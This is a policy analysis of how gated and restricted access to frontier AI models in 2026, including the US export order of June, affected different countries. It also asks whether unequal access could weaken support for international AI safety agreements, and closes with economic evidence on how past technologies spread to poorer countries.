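# Unequal Access to Frontier AI Models and International Support for AI Safety Agreements

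## What gated release is and which agreements it might affect

A gated release makes an artificial intelligence (AI) model available only to approved users, organisations or countries. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from a London defence think tank, traces the practice to 2019, when the US developer OpenAI published its text generator GPT-2 in stages. In 2026 access to the most capable models was restricted in this way, and for just under three weeks in June the US government barred all foreign nationals from two of them. This left most governments without access while the United Nations and others were asking them to support common rules for the same kind of model.

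Barbados, for example, hosted a summit on AI safety with the UN in its capital, Bridgetown, on 23 November 2026. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked member states to begin talks on a framework of shared safety measures, common approaches to testing and independent evaluation of advanced models. The Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that small states often get no say in rules that affect them. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants urged support for keeping the most capable models under human control and proposed shared regional pools of the chips that AI runs on. A government in Mottley's position has good reason to want the rules, since an AI agent run from another continent could hack a bank in Bridgetown.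 It also has reason to ask why it should help police a technology that it may not be allowed to use. It is unclear how common that reaction is, or whether it would harm an agreement.

### Models, gates and the countries outside them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model that reaches a country a year late may no longer be a frontier model. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines "frontier AI" about as loosely, as particularly capable general-purpose AI.

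Under an open release, anyone who accepts the developer's terms can use the model, usually over the internet. If the model is open-weight, anyone with suitable hardware can also download its trained parameters, called weights, and run it themselves. Gomes (2026) stresses in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that people can run and adapt a downloaded model without depending on the provider afterwards. Remote access lasts only as long as the provider and its government allow. For example, Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, had offered the European Union access to its restricted model Mythos, but in June 2026 the US ban ended the offer within days, as Chatham House recounts in *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

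Gated release can be more or less restrictive. Anthropic introduced Mythos in April 2026 as a "gated research preview". Its *Project Glasswing* names eleven outside partners, nearly all of them large US companies, and mentions over 40 further organisations that build or maintain critical software. *Asymmetry by Design*, from the US think tank IAPS, ties access to risk by promoting low-risk cybersecurity tools to everyone, managing access to medium-risk ones, and denying the riskiest to all but selected defenders. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) extends the idea to all AI systems and treats access as a sliding scale. Access also depends on who wants it and why. RUSI distinguishes between governments that want to assess a model, independent evaluators who test it, and defenders who use it to repair their own systems. A country can have one of these kinds of access without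 the others. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, tested Mythos and published its findings while the British public had no access. Price is also a barrier, since Mythos costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models, according to IAPS's *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*.

Gate length is the time between a model's first availability to approved users and its availability to a given excluded country. The open-weight lag is the time until the best open-weight model matches a given frontier model. In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) estimate from past trends that this lag is about eight months. Both are easy to confuse with the adoption lag, the time between a technology's invention and its first use in a country, which exists with or without a gate. Intensity of use, or how widely people use a technology once it has arrived, also varies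 between countries. Bengio and colleagues report that over half the population uses AI in some countries, and probably under a tenth across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. All of these contribute to the access gap, the difference between countries in the AI capability that their people and institutions can use at the same date, so gates are only one of its causes.

The Global South means the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. *Advancing a More Global Agenda for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Anthony, Sharma and Noor, 2024) uses the term for states and "Global Majority" for people. *Voice and Access in AI* (Adan, Trager and colleagues, 2024) uses "Global AI Majority", which includes parts of Eastern Europe, and distinguishes access to AI from a voice in governing it. Barbados, for example, has some voice through its vote at the UN but little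 access, since it has no frontier developer.

These countries share some grievances, but they do not act as one bloc. In July 2026, 29 countries, including Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela and ten African states, signed the founding agreement of China's World AI Cooperation Organisation (AsiaOne, *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body*, 2026). *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) records that a few weeks earlier Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama had joined Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on chip and AI supply chains. Kazakhstan joined both, and Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists it among the Chinese organisation's founders. India signed a declaration with the United States and eight other Pax Silica partners in November (Deccan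 Chronicle, *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026).

Access restrictions also do not follow the North-South divide. The June ban applied equally to France and Ghana. If exclusion alone turned governments against AI agreements, it should turn rich excluded governments against them too. RUSI describes the European reaction mainly as a push for home-grown models, and a government can want its own model and still favour testing rules.

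### The arguments for and against gating

The security case for gated release is that it gives defenders time to fix software before attackers get the model. Some researchers call this time an adaptation buffer. Ee and Kraprayoon argue that frontier models can find software flaws faster than people can repair them. Developers have to test a patch before they ship it, system administrators have to test it again, and a bad patch can itself do damage, as when a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike disrupted airports in 2024. If everyone gets the model on the same day, attackers can start at once, before the repairs are ready. A gate also keeps the number of dangerous users down while the developer works on safeguards. Anthropic says that Mythos had already found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities. The software developer Simon Willison, who had no access to the model,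 still found the security risks credible and called the extra time for trusted teams "a reasonable trade-off".

Excluded countries get part of this benefit. When Microsoft or the Linux Foundation repairs its code, a hospital in Nairobi that installs the update is safer too. But someone there has to install it, and poor countries have little capacity for such work. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, cited a count of 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). The head start also ends once open-weight models catch up, or sooner if someone steals the gated model.

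Ee and Kraprayoon, who favour managed access, concede that it has drawbacks: benefits arrive later, outsiders cannot check the developer's claims, and those with access are sharply divided from those without. Critics give more weight to this divide. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) warns that most governments and central banks could come to depend on US firms for their cybersecurity. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argues more broadly that limits on access concentrate control over AI itself. RUSI accepts that there are reasonable grounds for tiers of access but objects to how they are set. It questions who sets them, on what published criteria, and with what recourse for those left out.

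Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, criticizes restriction on safety grounds, arguing that where no supervised alternative exists, limits on open-weight models are likely to drive people to unapproved tools, deepen dependence on foreign cloud companies and send demand to suppliers outside Western regulation. Much of the evidence for this comes from smuggled chips and from employees who use banned chatbots at work. It shows that people get around restrictions, but it is weaker evidence about whole countries shut out of a single model.

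How far the two cases conflict depends on how access is restricted. Restricting a model with unusual hacking ability for a few months is fairly easy to defend if everyone receives the resulting patches. A ban by nationality is much harder to defend because it also shuts out allied testers and defenders. In its comment on the June directive, Chatham House argued that keeping foreign safety institutes away from the models weakened the shared evidence that a cross-border crisis would require.

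### What agreements need from countries that build no frontier models

International proposals for advanced AI fall roughly into three kinds, and they depend on non-builders to very different degrees.

Evaluation standards are agreed ways of testing models for dangerous capabilities and reporting the results. Countries without a frontier developer can vote for these standards at the UN and in standards bodies. They can also write the tests into procurement rules and law, so that a developer who skips them loses sales. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, told the Bridgetown summit that access to markets should depend on agreement to a set of safety principles. A small country that refuses to adopt the standards does limited damage, since most testing of a new model takes place where the developer is. But evaluation regimes also restrict access to information, because technical detail about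 dangerous capabilities can help attackers. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) concludes for this reason that any workable scheme must include tiered access, controlled sharing or delayed release. A government could therefore endorse test results that no institute it trusts is allowed to check.

Compute governance is the control of AI through the chips and data centres it needs. It depends more on customs enforcement than on votes. Gomes cites a US case in which a network smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, using shipping papers that hid the destination. To stop such smuggling, transit countries would have to control re-exports, and countries with data centres would have to set hosting rules, such as requiring operators to know who rents their machines. Tanner and colleagues describe a small first step,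 a US-funded platform that is meant to record where chips come from and speed their shipment, starting with Panama's ports and customs. Hosting rules concern relatively few countries. Research that Gomes cites found public cloud regions in 39 countries, only 30 of which offered the processors that AI needs. A country with no data centres and no transit trade has little cooperation to withhold. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes combining coordinated management of computing power with fair access to it and aid for developing countries, partly modelled on the World Trade Organization.

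Under a nonproliferation-style agreement, states accept limits on a dangerous technology and inspections of it, usually in return for access to its peaceful uses. The template is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose inspectors come from the International Atomic Energy Agency, and Gomes proposes a body with similar functions for AI. More ambitious versions would restrict frontier development everywhere. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers a joint global development project as one condition for relaxing such limits, and assumes that everyone outside the project would stay under the original restrictions. The paper acknowledges that the project would require perhaps unprecedented coordination between states and could become powerful relative to any single signatory, which is a serious concern for small states. States that don't build frontier models would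 have to sign, admit inspectors and, above all, refuse to shelter developers who move abroad to train models they may not train at home. A single hold-out could undo the arrangement if it had cheap electricity and a stock of chips, but states with neither could not, even in large numbers.

### From a closed gate to a weaker agreement

The argument that gating reduces support for AI agreements depends on four linked claims and fails if any one of them is false.

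| Link | Evidence that would confirm it | Evidence that would break it |
|---|---|---|
| The gate lengthens delay | Excluded countries put a capability to use later than similar countries inside the gate | An open-weight equivalent arrives before the excluded country was ready to use the original |
| Governments notice the delay and resent it | Officials complain about the gate itself, and began to do so after it closed | Officials say nothing, or complain about cost, electricity and language instead |
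| Resentment changes policy | Excluded governments drop rules that they used to back, while similar included ones keep backing them | Excluded governments back the rules anyway, with or without a demand for access |
| The policy change matters to the regime | Chips, developers or untested models move to the countries that refused | The regime works with only the builders and chip suppliers on board |

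Delay is the easiest of these to measure, but a six-month gate may make no difference to a ministry that needs two years to buy and install any new system.

Governments and publics can, however, resent being excluded even without a measurable delay. Perceived exclusion is their belief that others are keeping them from a technology, whether or not the real gap is large. Fable 5, the more widely available of the two models in the June ban, had been out for three days when the ban came, and it was back on 1 July. Users lost very little working time, but any government could see that Washington could switch the model off overnight. Public complaints are an imperfect measure of how much governments minded, because a government that wants chips or money has a motive to sound aggrieved.

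The step from resentment to policy is the hardest to establish, because other explanations fit the same behaviour. Tanner and colleagues report that in the written consultations before the UN's July 2026 dialogue on AI, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most others put safety first. This is weak evidence for an effect of gating, because the ranking covers governments in general, not just excluded ones, and Anthony and colleagues had described a similar difference in priorities two years before Mythos. They wrote that risks in the Global South had more to do with extraction, exclusion and marginalisation than with systemic failures. Lack of money could also explain the behaviour, since a ministry with no audit budget will neglect evaluation standards whether or not it can use the latest model. Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing*, counted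 fewer than twenty published independent audits of AI systems in use across the Global South in a decade, and blames a lack of funding.

Exclusion might even raise support for rules, because a state that cannot build frontier models has few other ways to restrain those who do. When an interviewer at Bridgetown asked Mottley whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a developer's models in an emergency, she said yes.

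Much then depends on what a country gets if it stays out of an agreement (its outside option), including what a rival supplier offers. ORF Middle East, a think tank, judges Chinese open-weight models good enough for most business work at a fraction of the price of US models. If that is right, Chinese models shorten the delay that gated release can cause and make it easier for a government that resents it to refuse the agreement.

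## Who could use the restricted models of 2026

Developers usually published the date a restricted model reached its first approved users. The dates it reached initially excluded countries come mostly from the press, which covered the European Union's wait closely and developing countries much less.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 through Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and repairing flaws in widely used software. About 50 organisations had access at first, and the UK's AI Security Institute was the only known foreign user, according to the Financial Times article *Anthropic to expand Mythos access to more than 15 countries*. Anthropic had no plan to release this version to the public, so most Americans could not use it either.

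On 2 June, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was adding about 150 organisations based in more than 15 countries to the programme. It refused to name the countries, the trade publication IDM reported, but a person familiar with the matter gave the Financial Times a list. The list as Durán gives it in *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners* has fifteen countries besides the United States: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland.

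Of the fifteen countries listed, the World Bank classifies fourteen as high-income and one, India, as lower-middle-income. The list includes no upper-middle-income countries, such as Brazil or South Africa, and no low-income countries. It comes from one anonymous source and may be incomplete. But adding the United States brings the total to sixteen, which is already "more than 15", so few countries may be missing.

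A count of countries also overstates how wide access was, because an "approved country" here is one with at least one approved organisation. India has more people than the other fourteen countries combined, but Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* reports only a small number of Indian users and names none of them. Some of the approved organisations were public bodies. CP24 (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the expansion included government organisations, and the Financial Times adds NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA.

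Anthropic chose partners by how much damage an attack on them could do. For most of the new partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This rule is not based on nationality, but it favours countries that are home to large software vendors, banks and payment networks. Anthropic accepted Swift and Euroclear, two financial networks based in Belgium, but a bank in Accra that depends on both would not qualify. The rule makes sense if the aim is to repair the most important code first. It is less useful to a government that wants to check its own tax or health systems, which nobody abroad will check for it.

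### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June, both built on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The government feared that foreign military and intelligence users could get around the safeguards and misuse these powerful models.

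The order applied to foreign citizens wherever they were. An Indian engineer in California lost the right to use the models, and so did Anthropic's own foreign employees. The government never published the text, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal basis. Under that act, the Commerce Department can privately inform a company that it needs a licence for any activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Officials had used such "is informed" letters fairly often to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. Just Security calls this order's breadth unprecedented because it applied to all foreigners everywhere and to products that had needed no licence the day before.

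Some observers suspected that the order was also motivated by a dispute between the Department of War and Anthropic. The department had labelled the company a supply chain risk in February, and the two were fighting over the label in court. If that dispute was part of the reason for the order, foreign users were affected without being its target. They had no way to tell, because nobody outside the government and the company could read the order or its reasons.

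Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company disabled both models for all customers, including Americans, because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the order did not require a general shutdown. Fable 5 remained unavailable to customers in the US and abroad until 1 July.

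During the shutdown, only the older Mythos Preview, which the order did not name, was available in some countries but not others. heise online's *Anthropic's AI Mythos*, drawing on Bloomberg reporting, says that the US firms Cisco and Dragos confirmed they still had access, while ENISA had lost it. The US bank JPMorgan Chase cut off access for its staff in Hong Kong. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* says that continued access followed "the export rule, not merit".

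On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "trusted" US organisations, which opened a gap between countries in access to the model. South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026) reports that there were more than 100 of these organisations, many of them among the largest US companies. Fatimah's *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that the administration did not explain how it would vet them. On 30 June, the government lifted the export controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

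The order therefore put foreign users of Mythos 5 behind American ones for only four days. The export controls ended on 30 June, and most of the later delay for foreign partners came from private negotiations over access. That day, Anthropic was still "coordinating" with the government over which international partners could have Mythos 5. A short update the next day announced that access to both models was back but did not list who had it. The European agency remained without access for at least another two months.

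### OpenAI's restricted models

OpenAI also restricted its strongest hacking models, but it gave more users access and offered it to the EU sooner. It limited GPT-5.5-Cyber, whose abilities were reportedly close to those of Mythos, to approved defenders. The Financial Times reports that OpenAI's group of trusted partners was larger than Anthropic's. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that OpenAI offered the European Commission access while Anthropic was still under pressure to offer it. *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026) reports that by September ENISA had received the successor, GPT-5.6-Cyber, and the newer GPT-6 Astra.

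OpenAI released the general-purpose GPT-5.6 models in two steps. On 26 June, at the US government's request, it limited access to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, reports that OpenAI set the general release for 9 July. The thirteen-day restriction applied to most Americans as well as to people in other countries.

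Fortune (2026) contrasts OpenAI's voluntary limit with the order that Anthropic received. The difference matters less to a user abroad, who waits in either case. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that this kind of process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from, among others, "global partners who need them". OpenAI has a commercial interest in the complaint because it sells to those partners, but the complaint does show that the company did not want the delay.

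An executive order of 2 June makes further delays of this kind likely. It asks developers to give the government early access to powerful models for up to 30 days before release. Durán notes that an earlier draft allowed up to 90 days. The test period creates a gap between countries only if the developer lets American partners use the model in the meantime. Otherwise, it delays everyone outside the government equally.

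### How long Europe waited

ENISA's wait is the best-documented case of a foreign government body seeking access to Mythos. The Next Web reports that euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several member states demanded access in the spring, after learning that the model had found flaws in systems that European banks and governments rely on. Anthropic made its offer after meeting with the Commission in San Francisco on 29 May. The June order followed, and the Commission did not confirm that ENISA had Mythos 5 until 10 September.

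ENISA gained access 22 weeks after the launch of Mythos Preview and 13 weeks after the launch of Mythos 5. According to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*, a newer version, Mythos 5.1, already existed by then, but ENISA did not have it.

European preparation, rather than the access restriction, accounts for some weeks of the delay, though the public record doesn't show how many. Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* reports that in June the EU still had to set up secure arrangements for using the model, and that ENISA had no active access at the time. This also makes it hard to say whether ENISA lost a working account or only an offer when the order came.

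The table lists the gate lengths for these models. "At least" marks cases where Anthropic had announced access but each organisation still had to pass a security check.

| Model | First approved users | US users | Allies and other rich countries | Developing countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 7 April | About 50 mostly US organisations at once; no public release | UK testers within weeks; 13 more countries after at least 8 weeks | India after at least 8 weeks; no known date for others |
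| Fable 5 | 9 June, open to all | No gate; offline 12 June to 1 July | Same as US | Same as US |
| Mythos 5 | 9 June, a few partners | Over 100 organisations from 26 June | ENISA after about 13 weeks, 11 weeks behind the US organisations | No known date |
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June | 13 days for those outside the preview | At most 13 days | At most 13 days |
| Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | By application | By application | By application |

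Countries had unequal access for long periods only to the models with unusual hacking ability. For ordinary work, such as drafting, coding or analysing data, Fable 5 gave everyone a Mythos-class model nine weeks after the Preview, or twelve weeks counting to its return in July. A health ministry in Ghana waited as long for it as an American firm outside Glasswing did, which weakens the claim that the restrictions of 2026 held back development in general. The stronger complaint concerns cybersecurity, where a wait of several months leaves a country's defenders without a tool while attackers may be getting closer to having one of their own. Anthropic expected other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months.

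The empty cells for developing countries may mean that organisations there applied and waited, or that few applied. European governments demanded access publicly and in detail, and journalists reported their demands. If a central bank in West Africa asked quietly and got no answer, there would be no similar record.

### What excluded governments and firms did

Banks, regulators and governments around the world that lacked access to Mythos first responded by lobbying for it, or at least for briefings on what it had found, the Financial Times reports. A European Commission spokesperson said that once the enforcement powers of the EU's AI Office began in August, the Commission would make sure to get access if it needed it, according to IAPP. Exclusion led the Commission to rely more on regulating frontier models, the opposite of what one would expect if exclusion weakened support for such rules.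 But the EU has a market that developers want to sell in and officials who can enforce the law. Most developing countries have neither, so their governments could react differently.

After 12 June, debate in Europe turned to technological dependence. French politicians from Jordan Bardella on the far right to Jean-Luc Mélenchon on the far left treated the ban as proof that Europe cannot rely on foreign companies for strategic technology. This account comes from SoftwareSeni's *Inside Project Glasswing and the Geopolitical Fight Over Mythos 5 Access*, a post on a software vendor's blog. The post is not strong evidence, but it fits RUSI's description of the European response as a push for home-grown models. Both politicians had argued for national independence from the United States long before Mythos, so the order mostly gave them a new example to support a view they already held.

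Firms reacted more practically. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustration among cybersecurity and technology companies that had planned work around the models before they became unavailable on a Friday evening. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to consider whether they need internal controls to establish the nationality of AI users. Anthropic shut out Americans as well as foreigners in June because it could not tell them apart. If many companies adopt such controls, a developer could obey a similar order by cutting off only foreigners, which would immediately create a gap in access between countries.

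Allied governments meanwhile sought a standing arrangement. Chatham House reports attempts at the G7, the group of seven large rich democracies, to renegotiate a "trusted partners" scheme for access to the most advanced models. Chatham House expected these discussions to increase fears of a divide between countries with and without access. The six G7 members other than the United States were already on the Financial Times' list, so such a scheme would mainly have protected access they had just gained. India, the only developing country on the list, is not a G7 member.

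These reactions were demands for access, independence or predictability, mainly from rich countries and large companies. None was a threat to abandon common testing rules.

### Pressures towards scarcer access

Leicht argues in *Cut Off*, an essay written after the launch of Mythos Preview, that 2026 was the start of a lasting change and that access to frontier models will become scarce and selective.

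The first reason to restrict access to a model is security, since restriction gives defenders a head start. Developers also have a commercial reason to screen customers, because rivals can train cheaper models on the outputs of a stronger one (a practice called distillation). Leicht argues that a company can't recover its research costs if competitors copy each model within six months. Screening against distillation would affect all advanced models, including those without unusual hacking ability.

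The second part is about computing power. Selling one more copy of a word processor costs almost nothing, but every answer from an AI model uses scarce chips. When chips run short, a developer has to choose between customers, and it can easily put off serving a distant country with few paying users. Leicht accepts that any given level of ability gets cheaper with time but argues that the newest models get more expensive.

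Finally, Leicht expects that once the US government has a formal say over who gets a model, it will use that power as leverage in trade and other disputes. A country could then meet every security requirement and still lose access over a tariff dispute. The June order supports the weaker claim that Washington can cut off access overnight, but there is no sign that Washington did so to win a concession from another country.

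Leicht's main remedy is for countries to offer cheap energy to US data centres in return for a contractual guarantee of frontier access. A developer that broke the promise would lose the power supply to an expensive data centre. This could work for Norway or the United Arab Emirates, but it offers little to a country that can't keep its own hospitals supplied with electricity.

Access to Chinese models may also become less certain. On 16 October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not use through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It also exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers. Open-source exports would get simplified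 licensing, and the commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* by the newsletter ChinaTalk.

These exemptions preserve most of the alternative to American models. A government that already runs a downloaded Chinese model can keep using it, and its citizens can still use Chinese chatbots. Access to the next generation is uncertain. If a new open-weight model needs a licence, even a simple one, Beijing can delay it, and countries that turned to Chinese models to escape American restrictions would depend on another government's permission.

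### Access in December 2026

Anthropic's strongest model now comes in two versions, both released on 9 November. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which passes many requests about cybersecurity and biology to less capable models when its safeguards flag them, as Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* explains. Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model without those safeguards, and organisations have to apply to use it. TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists two main access routes, one for security work and one for the life sciences.

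Access has so far been less scarce than Leicht predicted. The open version was released at the same time as the gated one, rather than months later. The price also fell. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a fragment of a word), while Mythos 5.2 costs $8 and $40. A better model at about a third of the price is evidence against the claim that each new frontier model must cost more than the last, although users who give it longer tasks may still pay more overall.

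Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes the security route, which has had three tiers since October. The lowest tier is for defensive work, such as analysing malware and responding to attacks. It is open to individuals as well as organisations, and Anthropic promises a decision in about two days. The middle tier is for teams that test systems by attacking them with permission. The target for a decision is two weeks, but high demand has slowed reviews. The highest tier covers attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank networks. It has no target time, and Anthropic reviews every application with the US government.

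The rules don't exclude any country by name, so on paper the delay that applicants face because of their country has fallen from months to days for defensive work. The requirements still favour applicants in rich countries. A testing firm seeking the middle tier has to show, for example, full membership of the international forum of incident response teams, a recognised accreditation, or credit for a recently discovered flaw. A smaller firm can instead offer a year-old business registration, two certified testers and evidence of past work. These requirements are reasonable for a tool that can break into computers, but they are easiest to meet where a security industry already exists. A small country's cyber agency should find it much easier to qualify for the lowest tier, since it mainly has to verify its identity, describe its work and follow basic security practices.

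Individual applicants must also prove their identity with a government photo ID, and organisations with a registration number and address. But an approved organisation's administrators can add colleagues themselves, and the programme's published rules do not require them to give those colleagues' nationality. The June order applied to individual foreigners, even those inside US companies, so a similar order could again force Anthropic to cut off Americans too.

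## How long past technologies took to reach poorer countries

ENISA waited 22 weeks for access to a Mythos model, but poorer countries have often waited decades for a new technology, even when nobody was withholding it.

### How economists measure diffusion

Early studies counted adopters. In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches plotted the share of American corn land planted with hybrid seed and found that it followed an S-shaped curve. This method needs surveys of who uses each technology, and these exist for few technologies and countries. It also counts a firm with one computer the same as a firm with a thousand.

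Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, used national totals instead, such as the tonnage of steamships or the number of computers. On a logarithmic scale, these totals follow a similar curve in most countries, rising steeply when the technology is new and then flattening. Shifting one country's curve sideways and then up or down is usually enough to match it to another's. The sideways shift gives the adoption lag between the two countries, and the vertical shift gives the difference in how intensively they use the technology.

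In simplified form, the curve is:

ln(use) = a + b·t + c·ln(t − τ − D)

Here "use" could be the number of telephone lines relative to the size of the economy, t is the year, and τ is the year of invention. D is the country's adoption lag, and a reflects how intensively the country uses the technology. The constants b and c are the same for every country but differ between technologies. The full equation also corrects for income, because richer countries buy more of most things.

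The lag appears only in the last term, which grows quickly just after a technology arrives and slowly later on. If the number of telephones is still growing fast in one country but levelling off in another with similar income, the first country probably got them later. The date of first use can therefore be estimated from the shape of the curve, without records of the first telephone.

*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) estimates how long the telephone took to reach 54 countries after its invention in 1876. The lag was 4 years at the 10th percentile and 92 years at the 90th. A country with the shorter lag would have got the telephone in 1880, and one with the longer lag in 1968. In 1980 the logarithm in the last term would be ln(100), or 4.6, for the first country and ln(12), or 2.5, for the second. By 2060 the values would be 5.2 and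 4.5. The effect of arriving late fades with time because the gap between the logarithms shrinks, in this case from 2.1 to 0.7.

For telephones, intensity ranges from about 12% to 90% of the Western average, and in the model these percentages do not change over time, so the effect of low intensity does not fade. The percentages are more like levels of productivity than counts of telephones, so 12% does not mean that a country has 12% as many lines.

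### Faster arrival and unequal use

Comin and Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention. They attribute at least a quarter of the differences in income per person between countries to differences in when technologies arrived.

Newer technologies spread faster. Comin and Hobijn's 2008 draft of *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* estimates that the lag between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country was about 4.3 years shorter for technologies invented a decade later. The trend was nearly the same before and after 1950, so it began long before the internet. Differences between technologies explained about three times as much of the variation in lags as differences between countries did. Steamships and motor ships reached sub-Saharan Africa 24 years later than the average country, and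 telephones 10 years later. The most recent technologies in the data arrived there only one or two years later than average.

Comin and Mestieri extended the method to intensity of use, covering 25 technologies and 139 countries. Adoption lags fell faster in poor countries than in rich ones, so arrival dates converged. But the gap in intensity widened, and non-Western countries used the average technology only 47% as intensively as Western ones. An earlier version, *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri Ferrer, 2013), illustrates both trends with two pairs of countries. Steamships and motor ships reached Indonesia 131 years after Britain, while personal computers reached Vietnam only 11 years after the United States. Yet the gap in intensity was larger for computers (1.6 on a logarithmic scale) than for ships (0.9).

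This may help explain why incomes grew apart even as technologies reached poorer countries sooner. The average Western income was 1.9 times the non-Western average in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. A growth model using Comin and Mestieri's estimates of adoption lags and intensity of use reproduced 75% of the increase in the income gap. Late arrival mattered most in the nineteenth century and low intensity of use in the twentieth. In the 2013 version of the paper, the model reproduced 80% of the increase, or 67% under a looser assumption about how demand for technology grows with income.

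These shares don't show how much of the income gap would disappear if poor countries used more technology. Comin and Mestieri do not try to explain why use diverged, and obstacles to using technology, such as bad roads or scarce credit, can also keep a country poor in other ways.

The most recent update is *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (2026), by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, three economists at the World Intellectual Property Organization, a UN agency. It added mobile networks, electric cars, and wind and solar power, for a total of 31 technologies in 139 countries. The average lag was 41 years, and developing economies used technologies 53% as intensively as advanced ones. One of the paper's regressions, which separates the two groups of countries, gives 44%. The table shows some of the individual estimates, with intensity converted from logarithms to percentages.

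| Technology | Year of invention | Countries with usable estimates | Average lag (years) | Average intensity (advanced economies = 100%) | What the data count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 1876 | 49 | 51 | 28% | Lines |
| Electricity | 1882 | 73 | 49 | 46% | Power generated |
| Cars | 1885 | 60 | 39 | 24% | Cars in use |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 63 | 14 | 50% | Computers |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 71 | 14 | 43% | Users |
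| Internet | 1983 | 43 | 6 | 44% | Users |
| 2G | 1991 | 23 | 8 | 110% | People within network range |
| 3G | 2001 | 43 | 7 | 98% | People within network range |
| 4G | 2009 | 32 | 2 | 135% | People within network range |

Fink and colleagues conclude that use has begun to converge for technologies invented after 1990, but they base this on only three technologies, 2G, 3G and 4G, and the data for all three measure coverage instead of use. A farmer who lives near a 4G mast but has no phone counts as covered. The mobile figures are therefore good evidence that networks now arrive quickly, but weak evidence of how much people use them. For the internet, where the data count users, intensity is still below half.

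The recent lags are also less certain than they look in the table. The paper's abstract gives a lag of 15 years for technologies invented after 2000, but the table includes only two of these, 3G and 4G, with average lags of 7 and 2 years. For inventions after 1990, lags seem to have fallen faster in advanced economies than in developing ones, which would reverse the earlier convergence between the two groups. That comparison uses only 12 estimates for advanced economies, and Fink and colleagues advise caution.

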